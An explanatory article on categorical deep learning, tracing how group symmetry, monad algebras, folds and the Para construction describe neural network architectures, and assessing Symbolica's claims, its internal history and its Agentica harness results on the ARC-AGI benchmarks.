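# Categorical deep learning and Symbolica's claim that category theory can structure neural networks

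## Network architectures, symmetry and category theory

Categorical deep learning is a proposal to use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose, to describe neural networks and eventually design them. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Position* as a single theory of network design. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind or at Symbolica AI, a startup that raised money on the idea. Three claims about the theory are separate: that it describes networks correctly, that it helps people build better ones, and that it makes networks safer or easier to understand. Someone can accept the first and still doubt that the theory has ever improved a network.

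### What an architecture is, and how people choose one

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. The architecture, which training leaves unchanged, specifies which operations the network applies, in what order, and which weights those operations share. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write a network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. The architecture defines f as a composition of simple linear and nonlinear transformations. The data, the training objective and the rule for updating θ are separate from the architecture.

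A fully connected layer gives every output its own weight for every input pixel. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with an output of the same size, that makes 784 × 784 weights, or about 615,000. Such a layer treats neighbouring pixels the same way as pixels in opposite corners, as the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* points out, so the network has to learn all spatial structure from the training data. A convolutional layer instead slides one small filter across the image, say 3 by 3 pixels, and uses the same nine weights at every position. This reuse, called weight tying, reduces the number of parameters and lets the network learn a feature only once, wherever it appears in the image, which is how Gavranović (2024) explained its appeal in the conference talk *Categorical Deep Learning*.

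Few design choices have such a clear rationale. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, alternates between attention layers, which mix information from different positions in a text, and small feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The standard feed-forward layer multiplied its input by a matrix, set the negative entries to zero, and multiplied the result by a second matrix. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried a gated version, which multiplies the input by two different matrices, passes one of the results through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two results together entry by entry. The extra matrix adds weights, so Shazeer narrowed the layer from 3,072 hidden units to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. After 524,288 training steps, the error on held-out text, measured as log-perplexity, was 1.677 for the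 standard layer, 1.636 for the gated variant SwiGLU, and 1.633 for another variant, GEGLU. Shazeer attributed the success to "divine benevolence" and offered no explanation for it.

SwiGLU has since become the usual choice in open large language models. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) still described the reasons for its advantage as unclear, but they offered a decent partial explanation, based on two-layer networks in an idealised regime where training behaves almost like a linear problem. There, the number of training steps needed grows with the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records, for each pair of training examples, how similarly the network's outputs respond to a change in the weights. With n examples and d input features, gating changes the growth of this number from n/d to n/d².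 Gated networks should therefore train faster, and in experiments they did, while the gap between performance on training data and on new data hardly changed.

Simon and colleagues generalise the point, writing that training methods came "largely through trial and error" and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They expect a theory to emerge, but one about how weights change during training, not about the structure of f. In the course handout *Architecture choice and training protocol*, Fleuret tells students that there is no universal solution and that they should start from something that already works.

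Language models are starting to automate this trial and error. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) presents a system in which a language model edits training code and learns from the results. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent redesign an image-recognition network over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent ran roughly a hundred experiments, changing one thing in each and keeping only the changes that improved the score. One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark. Safdar and Saadeldin note that this keep-or-discard rule is greedy hill-climbing, which explains most of the agent's tendency to make small, safe changes. Automation makes the search easier without supplying a design principle, so a theory of design now has a stronger competitor to beat.

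### Top-down and bottom-up specification

Gavranović and colleagues distinguish two ways practitioners describe a network. A top-down specification states the constraints the network must satisfy, for instance that shifting the input image sideways must shift the output by the same amount. A bottom-up specification lists the operations the network performs on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Libraries such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX work bottom-up. The engineer writes the operations, and the software computes the derivatives for training and can check, to a degree, that the array shapes are compatible.

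In the bottom-up style, all but the simplest programs make it hard to infer from the code which general properties are guaranteed. The top-down style starts with the guarantee, but somebody has to solve the constraint before there is any code to run. People have solved some constraints and released the solutions as libraries, including ones for networks that respect the reordering of a graph's nodes and one, e3nn, for networks that respect rotations, reflections and shifts in three-dimensional space. When nobody knows how to solve a constraint, nobody can build a layer from the specification. Gavranović and colleagues complain that researchers have put ample effort into each style in isolation but have lacked a theory expressive enough to handle both.

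### Geometric deep learning

Their example of a successful top-down approach is geometric deep learning, which derives network layers from the symmetries of the data. In *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues complained of a "veritable zoo" of architectures with few unifying principles, and of researchers who kept reinventing the same ideas under new names. To remedy this, they applied the approach of Felix Klein's Erlangen Programme to neural networks. Klein, a mathematician, proposed in 1872 to study each kind of geometry through the transformations that leave its properties unchanged.

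A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property of interest unchanged. Which transformations qualify depends on the task. Flipping the image is a symmetry for a network that analyses tissue slides, because a sample can go under the microscope either way up, but flipping a road sign may change its meaning. Performing two symmetries in a row gives another symmetry, doing nothing is a symmetry, and every symmetry has an inverse that undoes it. A collection with these properties, whose composition is also associative, is called a group.

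A network can respect a symmetry in two ways. If the task is to decide whether a photograph contains a cat, the answer should stay the same wherever the cat sits. This is invariance: f(g·x) = f(x), where x is the image and g·x is the image after the transformation g. If the task is to mark which pixels belong to the cat, the marking should move with the cat. This is equivariance:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

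Let g be "shift three pixels to the right". The left-hand side is the marking the network produces from the shifted photograph. The right-hand side is the marking it produces from the original photograph, then shifted by the same amount. The network is equivariant if the two sides are equal for every photograph and every shift in the group.

The equation does more than describe good behaviour, because one can solve it for the weights. An image of just two pixels, (x₁, x₂), is small enough to do by hand. Let the shift wrap around at the edge, so that it swaps the pixels. A linear layer with weights a, b, c and d turns the image into (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂). Swapping first and then applying the layer gives (ax₂ + bx₁, cx₂ + dx₁), while applying the layer and then swapping gives (cx₁ + dx₂, ax₁ + bx₂). These agree for every image only if a = d and b = c. Four free weights have become two, and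 the weight tying came out of the symmetry rather than out of an engineer's hunch. For a ring of n pixels the same argument cuts n² weights to n, and the resulting layer is a convolution. (The use of a small filter is a further assumption, that nearby pixels matter most to one another.)

This kind of restriction helps because symmetry rules out most candidate functions before training starts. Bronstein and colleagues show that if a function is known only to vary smoothly, the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The same approach applies well beyond photographs. If the symmetries are reorderings of a graph's nodes, it accounts for graph neural networks, in which nodes pass messages to their neighbours, and for the transformer's self-attention. Researchers have also applied it to data on spheres and meshes.

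Geometric deep learning has a limitation that is relevant to Shazeer's experiment. It mostly derives linear layers, one at a time. Designers then put nonlinear functions between those layers, and the symmetries usually give no reason to prefer one function to another, although Gavranović and colleagues observe that the choice often matters.

### Steps that cannot run backwards

A more basic limit follows from the definition of a group: every element needs an inverse. Plenty of computation has none. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths from a starting point through a network of roads, is the standard example. It keeps an estimate of the distance to each place, beginning with 0 for the start and infinity for everywhere else, and repeatedly applies one rule:

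d(u) ← min( d(u), smallest value of d(v) + w(v→u) over the neighbours v )

Here d(u) is the current estimate for place u, and w(v→u) is the length of the road from v to u. Suppose that one-way roads lead to u from two neighbours, one 3 km from the start and 4 km from u, the other 2 km from the start and 6 km from u. The routes through them are 7 km and 8 km long, so the rule sets d(u) to 7 whether the old estimate was 9, 12 or infinity. Because the old estimate cannot be recovered from the new one, the update has no inverse and cannot belong to a group.

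A neural network can still compute a minimum. Graph neural networks resemble the Bellman-Ford algorithm closely enough that researchers have long used the pair as the textbook example of a network that matches an algorithm. But researchers lack a way to write that match as a constraint, like the equivariance equation, and then solve it. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) attribute the difficulty to arithmetic: networks add and multiply real numbers, while path-finding takes minima and sums over numbers that include infinity, and no simple equation reconciles the two. They turned to category theory for a description abstract enough to cover both. In his talk, Gavranović listed other cases that symmetry groups can't describe, including recursion and programs that write to external memory. This limit may never affect someone who classifies photographs,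 but it arises almost immediately when a network has to carry out an algorithm.

### Categories, functors and endofunctors

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. When one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow. Composition is associative, so the way a chain of arrows is grouped does not affect the result. Each object also has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it composes with unchanged.

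Programmers use a category every day, with types as its objects and the functions between them as its arrows. Milewski (2014), in a series that teaches category theory to programmers, treats a type as a set of values, such as the integers or all strings of characters. Suppose the function f writes an integer as a string, so that 1024 becomes "1024", and the function g counts the characters in a string. Composing them gives g∘f ("g after f"), which returns the number of digits in a non-negative integer.

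A functor is a map from one category to another that keeps these connections intact. Milewski (2015) stresses that it acts on arrows as well as objects. On objects, the familiar list functor sends the type "integer" to the type "list of integers". On arrows, it sends f to the function that applies f to each entry, which most programming languages call "map". MobyLab's programming tutorial *Functor* also uses the conversion of integers to strings as an example. Mapping f over [7, 42, 1024] gives ["7", "42", "1024"], and mapping g over that gives [1, 2, 4]. Mapping g∘f over the original list also gives [1, 2, 4]. A functor must always preserve composition in this way, and it must send identity arrows to identity arrows. A version of "map" that also reversed the list would fail, because mapping the identity function would reverse the list instead of leaving it unchanged.

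An endofunctor is a functor from a category to itself. Lists are an example, because a list of integers is itself a type, so one can also form lists of lists. Dalhousie University's *Functors* explains that the functors programmers use in Haskell are all endofunctors.

A group is a category with a single object in which every arrow has an inverse. In general, a category's arrows need not have inverses, so they can also represent irreversible updates such as Bellman-Ford's. Gavranović and colleagues build on this generality.

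### Work before the 2024 paper

They were not the first to bring the fields together. They credit Christopher Olah with conjecturing in 2015, in the language of functional programming (a style that builds programs by composing functions), that common network designs correspond to standard ways of processing lists and trees. Other work started from training, in which backpropagation works backwards through a network to find how each weight contributed to the error. *Backprop as Functor*, by Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, showed that gradient descent with a fixed step size is a functor from functions with parameters to rules for updating their parameters, so one can find the update rule for a large network by composing the rules for its parts. Gavranović's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), extended this work to a categorical account of backpropagation, architectures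 and supervised learning together. It compares deep learning to alchemy, rich in recipes but with "no periodic table of neural network architectures". By October 2024 the literature had grown so much that Crescenzi, in *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), gave up on a general survey and covered only four strands of it.

The theorists hold that category theory can describe both the constraints on a neural network and the code that implements it, in one framework that covers everything from image filters to recursive programs. Symbolica is betting commercially that the same mathematics will yield models that reason reliably and that people can inspect. Doubters reply that a correct description of a network does not necessarily lead to a better one. Gavranović conceded in his talk that the transformer's attention mechanism challenges the assumption that designers must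 build structure in by hand.

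## The theorists' case: architectures as algebras

Gavranović and colleagues presented their theory at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguing that a field should take a certain direction. The published title is "Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures". The conference website still lists the work under an earlier, less sweeping title, as *Position Paper* by Araujo, Dudzik and colleagues, with the names in a different order and therest of the claim given as "An Algebraic Theory of Architectures". A footnote in the published version asks readers to read the last words together as "{Theory of All Architectures}", so the intended claim is that the theory covers all architectures and uses algebra to do it. This is looser than the technical meaning of "algebraic theory" in mathematics, which is a fixed list of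 operations and equations, like the list that defines a group. The paper does not propose one such list for every neural network.

The central claim, by contrast, became more tentative. The first version stated as fact that the theory accounts for architectures, gives criteria for correct weight tying and informs new designs. The published version presents the same sentence as a "position" and introduces it with "we hypothesise that more is true".

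### Equivariant layers as homomorphisms

The theorists begin by restating equivariance without referring to groups. Their main tool is the monad, an endofunctor M with two extra maps for every set X. The unit goes from X to M(X), and the multiplication goes from M(M(X)) to M(X), flattening two layers into one. The monad laws require that adding a layer with the unit and then flattening changes nothing, and that three layers flatten to the same result in either order.

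For a group G, the relevant monad is M(X) = G × X. An element (g, x) can be thought of as a piece of data x with a transformation g yet to be applied. The unit pairs x with the identity transformation, which does nothing. The multiplication combines two transformations into one by sending (g, (h, x)) to (gh, x).

An algebra of this monad is a set A with a map a from M(A) to A that applies the transformation g to the element x, so a(g, x) = g·x. The map must respect the monad's unit and multiplication, which here means that the identity transformation leaves x unchanged and that g·(h·x) = (gh)·x. These are exactly the conditions for a group to act on a set.

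A homomorphism between two algebras, (A, a) and (B, b), is a map f from A to B that gives the same result whether the operation comes before or after it:

f(a(g, x)) = b(g, f(x))

In dot notation, this is the equivariance equation, f(g·x) = g·f(x). A two-pixel layer that is equivariant to swapping has a matrix of the form [[a, b], [b, a]]. With a = 2 and b = 1, the input (3, 5) gives (2×3 + 1×5, 1×3 + 2×5) = (11, 13), and the swapped input (5, 3) gives the swapped output (13, 11). With an untied matrix such as [[2, 1], [0, 3]], the same inputs give (11, 15) and (13, 9), which are not swapped versions of each other.

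The input and output algebras can differ. For invariance under swapping, every transformation does nothing in the output algebra, and the layer [[a, b], [c, d]] must have a = b and c = d, so each output depends only on the sum of the two pixels. The appendices treat several established networks in the same way. For graph neural networks, a reordering of the nodes must act on the input's table of connections as well as on the data at each node, while the output algebra contains only the node data. The first layer of a spherical convolutional network maps a signal on a sphere to a signal on the set of all rotations.

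So far only the vocabulary is new, and Gavranović called this move "in many ways, a trivial step". It is useful because it lets one drop the requirement for inverses. The definition of the monad G × X never uses them, so G can be a monoid, which is a collection with composition and an identity but not necessarily inverses. For example, the Bellman-Ford algorithm repeatedly caps a distance estimate at the length of some known route. Capping at 9 and then at 7 is the same as capping at 7, and a cap of infinity does nothing, so caps form a monoid. The homomorphism equation becomes f(min(c, x)) = min(c, f(x)). Setting x to infinity gives f(c) = min(c, k), where k = f(∞). The only functions that satisfy the constraint are therefore caps, with k as the one free number. This toy case is well short of a network that learns shortest paths, but it gives a constraint built from irreversible operations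 that one can write down and solve.

### Folds over lists and trees

The next step also discards the unit and the multiplication. An algebra of a plain endofunctor F is a set X with a map from F(X) to X, and the map doesn't have to satisfy any laws. Crescenzi explains F as a signature, which lists the ways to build something, and the map as the constructor that builds it.

For lists the endofunctor is 1 + A × X. Here 1 stands for a set with one element, + means "either, or", and × means a pair. An element is therefore either an empty marker or an item from A paired with something from X. Lists are an algebra of it, because there are two ways to make a list: take the empty list, Nil, or attach an item h to the front of an existing list t, written Cons(h, t). Any other algebra consists of a set of states, a starting state r₀, and a rule r₁ that combines an item with a state. A homomorphism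 f from lists to that algebra must satisfy two equations:

f(Nil) = r₀

f(Cons(h, t)) = r₁(h, f(t))

Programmers call such a function a fold. Let the starting state be 0 and the rule be s′ = h + 0.5s, where s is the old state and h is the next item. The list [2, 3] is Cons(2, Cons(3, Nil)), so the fold works from the right. The empty list gives 0, the item 3 gives 3 + 0.5×0 = 3, and the item 2 gives 2 + 0.5×3 = 3.5. Attaching a 4 to the front gives 4 + 0.5×3.5 = 5.75, which can be computed from the new item and the old answer, without the old list. Gavranović and colleagues say that the fold equations generalise equivariance in the sense that an operation on the input has a predictable effect on the output, even though attaching an item makes the list longer and is not a symmetry of it.

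In the pixel example, equivariance under swapping left two weights free. Here, once the starting state r₀ and the rule r₁ are chosen, exactly one homomorphism from lists exists, because the two equations fix its value on every list.

A recurrent neural network has the same form. It keeps a state, usually a long vector, and updates it with the same small network, called the cell, for each item in a sequence. If the factor of 0.5 in the example is learned in training instead of fixed, the fold becomes a very small recurrent network.

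Changing the endofunctor changes the data structure. The endofunctor A + X² gives binary trees, in which each tree is either a labelled leaf or a pair of smaller trees. The fold computes a result for each smaller tree and combines the two. With learned parameters, the fold becomes a recursive neural network, a design researchers have used to judge the sentiment of a sentence from its parse tree.

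Reversing the arrow gives a coalgebra, a map from X to F(X), which takes things apart rather than building them as an algebra does. One example is a Mealy machine, a standard model of an automaton, which uses its current state to respond to each input with an output and a new state. Gavranović and colleagues describe recurrent networks that produce an output at every step as learnable Mealy machines. A simpler coalgebra produces an endless stream of outputs from a starting state x. If each output is w times the state and each new state is v times the old one, the stream is wx, wvx, wv²x and so on. With w = 1, v = 0.5 and x = 8, it begins 8, 4, 2, 1. As a linear layer, this would be a matrix with infinitely many entries, all determined by w and v.

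### Weight tying in Para

These calculations of shared weights assume linear maps, but recurrent cells are rarely linear. The calculations also don't represent weights as separate objects, so the 0.5 in the example is just part of a function. Gavranović and colleagues address both problems by moving to a setting called Para, developed in earlier work on backpropagation.

In Para, an arrow from A to B is a pair (P, f), where P is a set of possible parameter values and f maps a parameter and an input to an output. Composing two arrows keeps the parameters of both. If the first layer multiplies its input by p and the second by q, the composite has the parameter pair (p, q) and sends x to qpx.

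Para also has arrows between arrows, which makes it a 2-category. These higher arrows, called reparameterisations, are maps from one parameter set to another that turn one parametric function into another. The important one is the copy map, which sends p to (p, p). Applying it to the two multiplying layers makes them share a single weight p, so the network sends x to p²x. Crescenzi points out that the copy map also describes training on a batch, where each example gets its own copy of the model and all the copies share the same parameters.

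With weights as separate objects, the fold equation no longer holds exactly. One side folds the tail of a list with parameter p and then applies the cell with its own parameter q, while the other side folds the whole list with p alone. The two functions take different parameters, so they cannot be equal, but copying p into both slots makes them agree. Category theorists say that such an equation holds laxly, meaning that a specified map, rather than equality, connects its two sides.

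The paper's main result on weight tying, Theorem G.10, applies this idea to algebras of monads. One law of an algebra equates acting twice with acting once, as in g·(h·x) = (gh)·x. If the action has weights, acting twice requires two sets of them and acting once requires one, so connecting the two sides laxly requires a map from P to P × P. The other law equates a trivial action with doing nothing. Doing nothing requires no weights, so there must also be a map that discards P. By the theorem, these two maps are always compatible. For instance, applying the first map to an element p of P and then discarding either half of the result returns p. When P is an ordinary set, both halves must therefore equal p, so the first map must be the copy map, and weight tying follows from the laws of the algebra.

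This is a neat result, but it assumes a network that already obeys those laws. It doesn't cover a network in which each step has its own weights, so it gives no reason to expect such a network to perform worse.

### Proofs, conjectures and hopes

Gavranović and colleagues give solid constructions. They prove Theorem G.10, show that certain ordinary monads carry over to Para, and write out how five cells unroll into full networks, including the copy map in each case.

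The general step from cell to network is still a conjecture. When there are no parameters, a result that goes back to the mathematician Max Kelly guarantees, for suitable endofunctors, a monad with exactly the same algebras, so a one-step rule carries the same information as the complete procedure built from it. Conjecture G.12 is that this also holds with parameters. The main text is written as though this were settled, describing recurrent and recursive networks as "lax algebras for free parametric monads". The appendix works through its examples with endofunctors instead, citing space and clarity. The claim to have one general account of the examples depends on the conjecture, though the individual examples don't.

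Para admits nonlinear functions, which is an advance on deriving linear layers one at a time, but it gives no grounds for choosing one nonlinear function over another. For example, a plain recurrent cell is an algebra of the same endofunctor as an LSTM, a more elaborate cell with gates that control what it remembers. The theory specifies the wiring around the cell but not what goes inside it, and questions like Shazeer's are about the inside. Gavranović and colleagues also suggest, but do not build, networks that can learn only well-typed functions, meaning functions whose inputs and outputs are guaranteed to be of the right kind. They hope eventually for verifiable AI.

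The theorists do not train any networks. Their appendices contain definitions, proofs, string diagrams and short fragments of Haskell code, but no datasets or accuracy figures. The closest thing to an experiment comes from earlier work on training. Crescenzi describes a Python library that Cruttwell, Gavranović and others built on Para and related constructions. It was used to train a classifier of handwritten digits to an accuracy comparable with that of conventional tools. This is good evidence that the mathematics describes training correctly, but the experiment was never meant to show an improvement over those tools.

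### How much "all" covers

The paper derives two families of networks. The first row of the table gives constraints on layers, and the other rows give whole networks built from a cell.

| Endofunctor | What it describes | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| G × X | transformations by a group | convolutional, graph and spherical networks |
| 1 + A × X | lists | recurrent networks that read a sequence |
| A + X² | binary trees | recursive networks |
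| O × X, arrow reversed | streams of outputs | recurrent networks that generate a sequence |
| I → O × X, arrow reversed | Mealy machines | recurrent networks that read and write |
| O × (I → X), arrow reversed | Moore machines, whose current output ignores the current input | a recurrent variant |

The transformer has no row of its own. It is covered through geometric deep learning, which treats self-attention as a layer on a graph that respects reordering of the nodes. A layer that adds the average of all positions to each one also respects reordering, so the constraint allows attention but does not single it out.

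Andrew Dudzik, one of the paper's co-authors, acknowledged this gap in *Tensor Species* (Dudzik, Veličković and colleagues, 2025), a talk he gave a year after the paper first appeared. He described the paper as "a category theory paper disguised as a machine learning position paper" and put attention under the heading "The Big Problem". According to the talk, nobody seems to know a good "purely algebraic" theory of attention. The calculation itself is short. Each position compares a query with a key from every available position, which gives a list of scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values stored at those positions. A theory that borrows its structures from conventional programming has no obvious place for this averaging. A conventional program that finds two matching records picks one of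 them, and a blend of the two would usually be nonsense.

Transformers also fit the list example awkwardly. Text is a list, and the paper's best-developed construction is for lists, but Dudzik and colleagues observe that a language model treats its tokens (words or fragments of words) almost as an unordered bag. Apart from a mask that stops each position from looking ahead, the model loses the order unless engineers add it back as extra data. This still works better than building the list structure in, so the winning design for text, the most important application, has less of the structure that the theory describes well.

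The talk also raises a problem of scale. A conventional program can store an ordering of ten items in a few dozen bits, but a network that gives every possible ordering its own coordinate in a vector needs 10!, or 3,628,800, numbers. Constructions that are practical in ordinary programming can therefore be impractical in a network, and Dudzik and colleagues warn that "simply porting existing ideas won't do". They still believe that abstract mathematics can inform new architectures, "even though history suggests otherwise".

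Two years after the position paper, Abbott and Zardini's *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) still began from the premise that the field lacks a formal framework for describing architectures. They support the categorical approach and credit Para with describing backpropagation and data types, but they find that it leaves out broadcasting, the way an operation on one row of numbers extends to a whole table. Softmax, for example, can be applied along the rows or down the columns of a two-by-three table. Both versions produce another two-by-three table, but they are different functions, and the usual notation often fails to distinguish them. Abbott and Zardini define new categories that record the difference and use them to describe the full architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model. Their software can also compile such descriptions into PyTorch code.

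## Symbolica's case and its record

Gavranović and colleagues offered a language for describing architectures. George Morgan, Symbolica's founder and chief executive, promised a good deal more: small models that would beat the transformer and whose reasoning people could check. (His company has no connection with the computer algebra library of the same name.)

### The argument for specifying structure

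Morgan spent four years at Tesla working on its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and left in 2022. He told Goldman (2024), in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit*, that Elon Musk and Tesla's head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, had "cranked the scale knob" by adding data and computing power, but full self-driving still didn't arrive. Morgan concluded that the architecture needed more deliberate design.

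At its strongest, Morgan's argument extends the two-pixel example from images to reasoning. In that example, knowing the symmetry in advance halved the number of weights to learn. A transformer has little of this knowledge built in, so it has to learn the structure of its task from a huge number of examples. But people already know a lot about the structure of some tasks. A programming language, for instance, has a written grammar and written rules about types. If category theory could turn such a specification into an architecture, the network would have less to learn and would need less data and fewer weights. Morgan told VentureBeat that other companies use large amounts of compute "to learn the structure that we could have specified initially". According to SiliconANGLE (2024), he told TechCrunch that this would put "structured reasoning capabilities in much smaller models".

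Morgan expected structured models to be easier to interpret, because their designers would know what structure they had put in. He told VentureBeat that regulators could use the same formal description of that structure. This argument is weaker than the one about data, because a description of an architecture doesn't specify the weights, and two networks with the same architecture can compute very different things.

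Symbolica planned to sell architectures rather than a single model. A customer would list its constraints, Symbolica would derive an architecture that met them, and the customer would train it on its own data. Morgan told Albergotti (2024), in *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman's approach to AI*, that many tiny models could each be far better than GPT-4 at one task, and that they wouldn't hallucinate. Albergotti had not seen the technology and declined to vouch for it. Morgan told Goldman he was "exceedingly confident" of success and promised "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer". The first product was to be a coding assistant. Morgan expected to launch it in early 2025, once the company had hired people and trained the model, according to Tong in *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*.

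### From hypergraphs to category theory

Symbolica worked on symbolic reasoning by hypergraph rewriting before it turned to category theory. Lessard and Gavranović, then its research leads, gave this history in a 2024 comment on an online post about the company's job adverts. The first $2 million paid for the work on rewriting. In an ordinary graph each edge joins two nodes, while in a hypergraph an edge can join any number of them. A rewriting rule finds a pattern and replaces or extends it. For example, wherever A is a parent of B and B is a parent of C, a rule might add that A is a grandparent of C. Symbolica hoped that rewriting would make learning more efficient, but the approach was "eventually shown unviable". Lessard and Gavranović did not explain how this was shown. In late 2023, after Gavranović had finished his thesis, the company reorganised much of its research around categorical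 deep learning.

Goldman reported a simpler version, in which the investor Vinod Khosla provided the $2 million to prove that category theory could bring reasoning to AI models, and Morgan "delivered that, very credibly". The research leads' version is more believable because they worked inside the company and had little reason to publicize an abandoned plan.

In April 2024 Symbolica, which then had 16 staff, announced a $31 million funding round led by Khosla Ventures. Some reports give the figure as $33 million, which includes earlier seed money. Lessard and Gavranović attributed the investment both to the theory and to the progress of a separate engineering team, which was working on a model that handled text but, unlike GPT-style models, did not generate it one token at a time. Symbolica planned to merge the two lines of work.

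Khosla admitted to Goldman that he did not understand the 2024 paper. He reasoned that "when these really smart people gravitate to an idea, it's an important idea". He estimated that he had backed 40 to 50 AI companies since 2012, and he thought this one had a "reasonably good shot". The round therefore shows that an experienced investor trusted the people involved, but it is very weak evidence about the mathematics.

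### The break with the category theorists

In *Category Theorists in AI*, the mathematician John Baez (2025) called what happened next a "cautionary tale" showing that someone who raises a fortune on your idea can still fire you. By his account, Morgan hired several category theorists at Gavranović and Lessard's suggestion, including Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani, but was never fully convinced and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After prolonged disagreements, Morgan fired some of the theorists and had one of them removed from the office on the spot. Another resigned. Baez does not say who left.

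This account is one-sided and second-hand. Baez never worked at Symbolica, and he counts many of the category theorists now working in AI as friends. He says nondisclosure agreements keep the people involved from discussing the events publicly, so they cannot confirm or correct his account. Neither Morgan nor anyone speaking for Symbolica replied in the long comment thread under the post. If Baez is right, within about ten months Symbolica lost much of the expertise it had advertised in its funding round. He does not say whether the research itself was failing.

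### How Agentica works

Symbolica's next release was the Agentica SDK, introduced on December 9, 2025. It is a harness in which existing language models solve problems by writing and running code, rather than a new architecture.

An agent in Agentica works inside a Python session that stays open, so it can run a few lines of code, look at the result and reuse the same variables later. Developers can add their own data and functions to the session and specify the type of answer the agent must return. The framework checks types as the code runs, so an agent that should return a list of numbers can't return a paragraph of text. An agent can also call a function that starts another agent, and give it part of the problem with only the data that part needs. This way, no single model has to keep the whole history in its context.

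Symbolica tested the harness on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles published by the nonprofit ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An Agentica agent writes the rule as a Python function. It might guess that the rule reverses each row, run that function on the examples, find that one output doesn't match, and try reversing the order of the rows instead. When it finishes, it returns the code with an explanation. The whole puzzle-solving agent is 350 lines of Python.

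### The ARC-AGI scores

Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) gives scores on the benchmark's 120 public puzzles for three models, with and without the harness.

| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per task alone | Cost per task with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |
| GPT 5.2 | 59.81% (107 puzzles) | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
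| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |

The figure for GPT 5.2 without the harness covers only 107 of the 120 puzzles. On all 120, it is 53.33%. Both percentages work out to 64 puzzles solved, so the lower one evidently counts the 13 missing puzzles as failures. If the model had solved all 13, it would have scored about 64%, so the gain from the harness is between 6 and 17 points. The costs for the two Claude models with Agentica are based on the assumption that 85% of the input tokens come from a cache, at a lower price.

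The harness helped every model, and it helped the weakest one most, at more than seven times the cost. Most of that improvement probably came from running code and from the extra computation, and less of it from delegation. With Opus 4.5, Agentica used an average of 1.4 agents per attempt, counting the first, so at least 60% of the attempts involved no delegation. Symbolica also cites a rival harness with a Python session but no sub-agents. It scored 68.33%, which Symbolica calls comparable to its own 70.27% with GPT 5.2.

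The benchmark also slightly overstates how well a solver writes programs. A solver gets two tries at each test grid, so if a puzzle has two test grids, one program may get the first right and a different program the second. The solver then gets full marks for the puzzle even though neither program captured the rule.

In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Agentica with Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games for $1,005, a result the company labelled "unverified". Agentica passed 113 of 182 levels, about 62%, and finished 7 of 25 games. Its score is lower than its share of levels passed because the benchmark also measures how many actions a player needs compared with people. Symbolica gave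 scores of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone, at a cost of $8,900, and 0.3% for GPT 5.4.

### Why ARC Prize ranks harnesses separately

ARC Prize wants every test-taker to follow the same procedure, so that nobody gains from extra information or a ready-made strategy. On ARC-AGI-2, it gives a model the puzzle, and the model must return a grid without using tools or running code. Systems with their own harness go on a separate community leaderboard, where most scores are self-reported.

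The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model, at maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes and 98.6% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize also ran the model in a harness that let it execute code, and described those results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools", a description that also fits Agentica's scores.

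As of November 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* did not list Agentica, but it listed many similar systems. An agent dated March 2026 that searches its game logs with Python scripts scored 50.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. By July, three harnesses had scored between 99% and 100%, one of them for $400. Newer models may explain part of that increase. But ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, scored only 5.2% in May, although it had memory and code execution. A harness has to be well made to score 36%, and Symbolica's engineers deserve credit for that.

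The underlying models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, about ten points above the best score Symbolica reported with Agentica in February. The two scores come from different puzzle sets, which ARC Prize considers closely matched in difficulty. GPT-6.2 also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that used OpenAI's own context-management features, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, where entries must run offline, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before.

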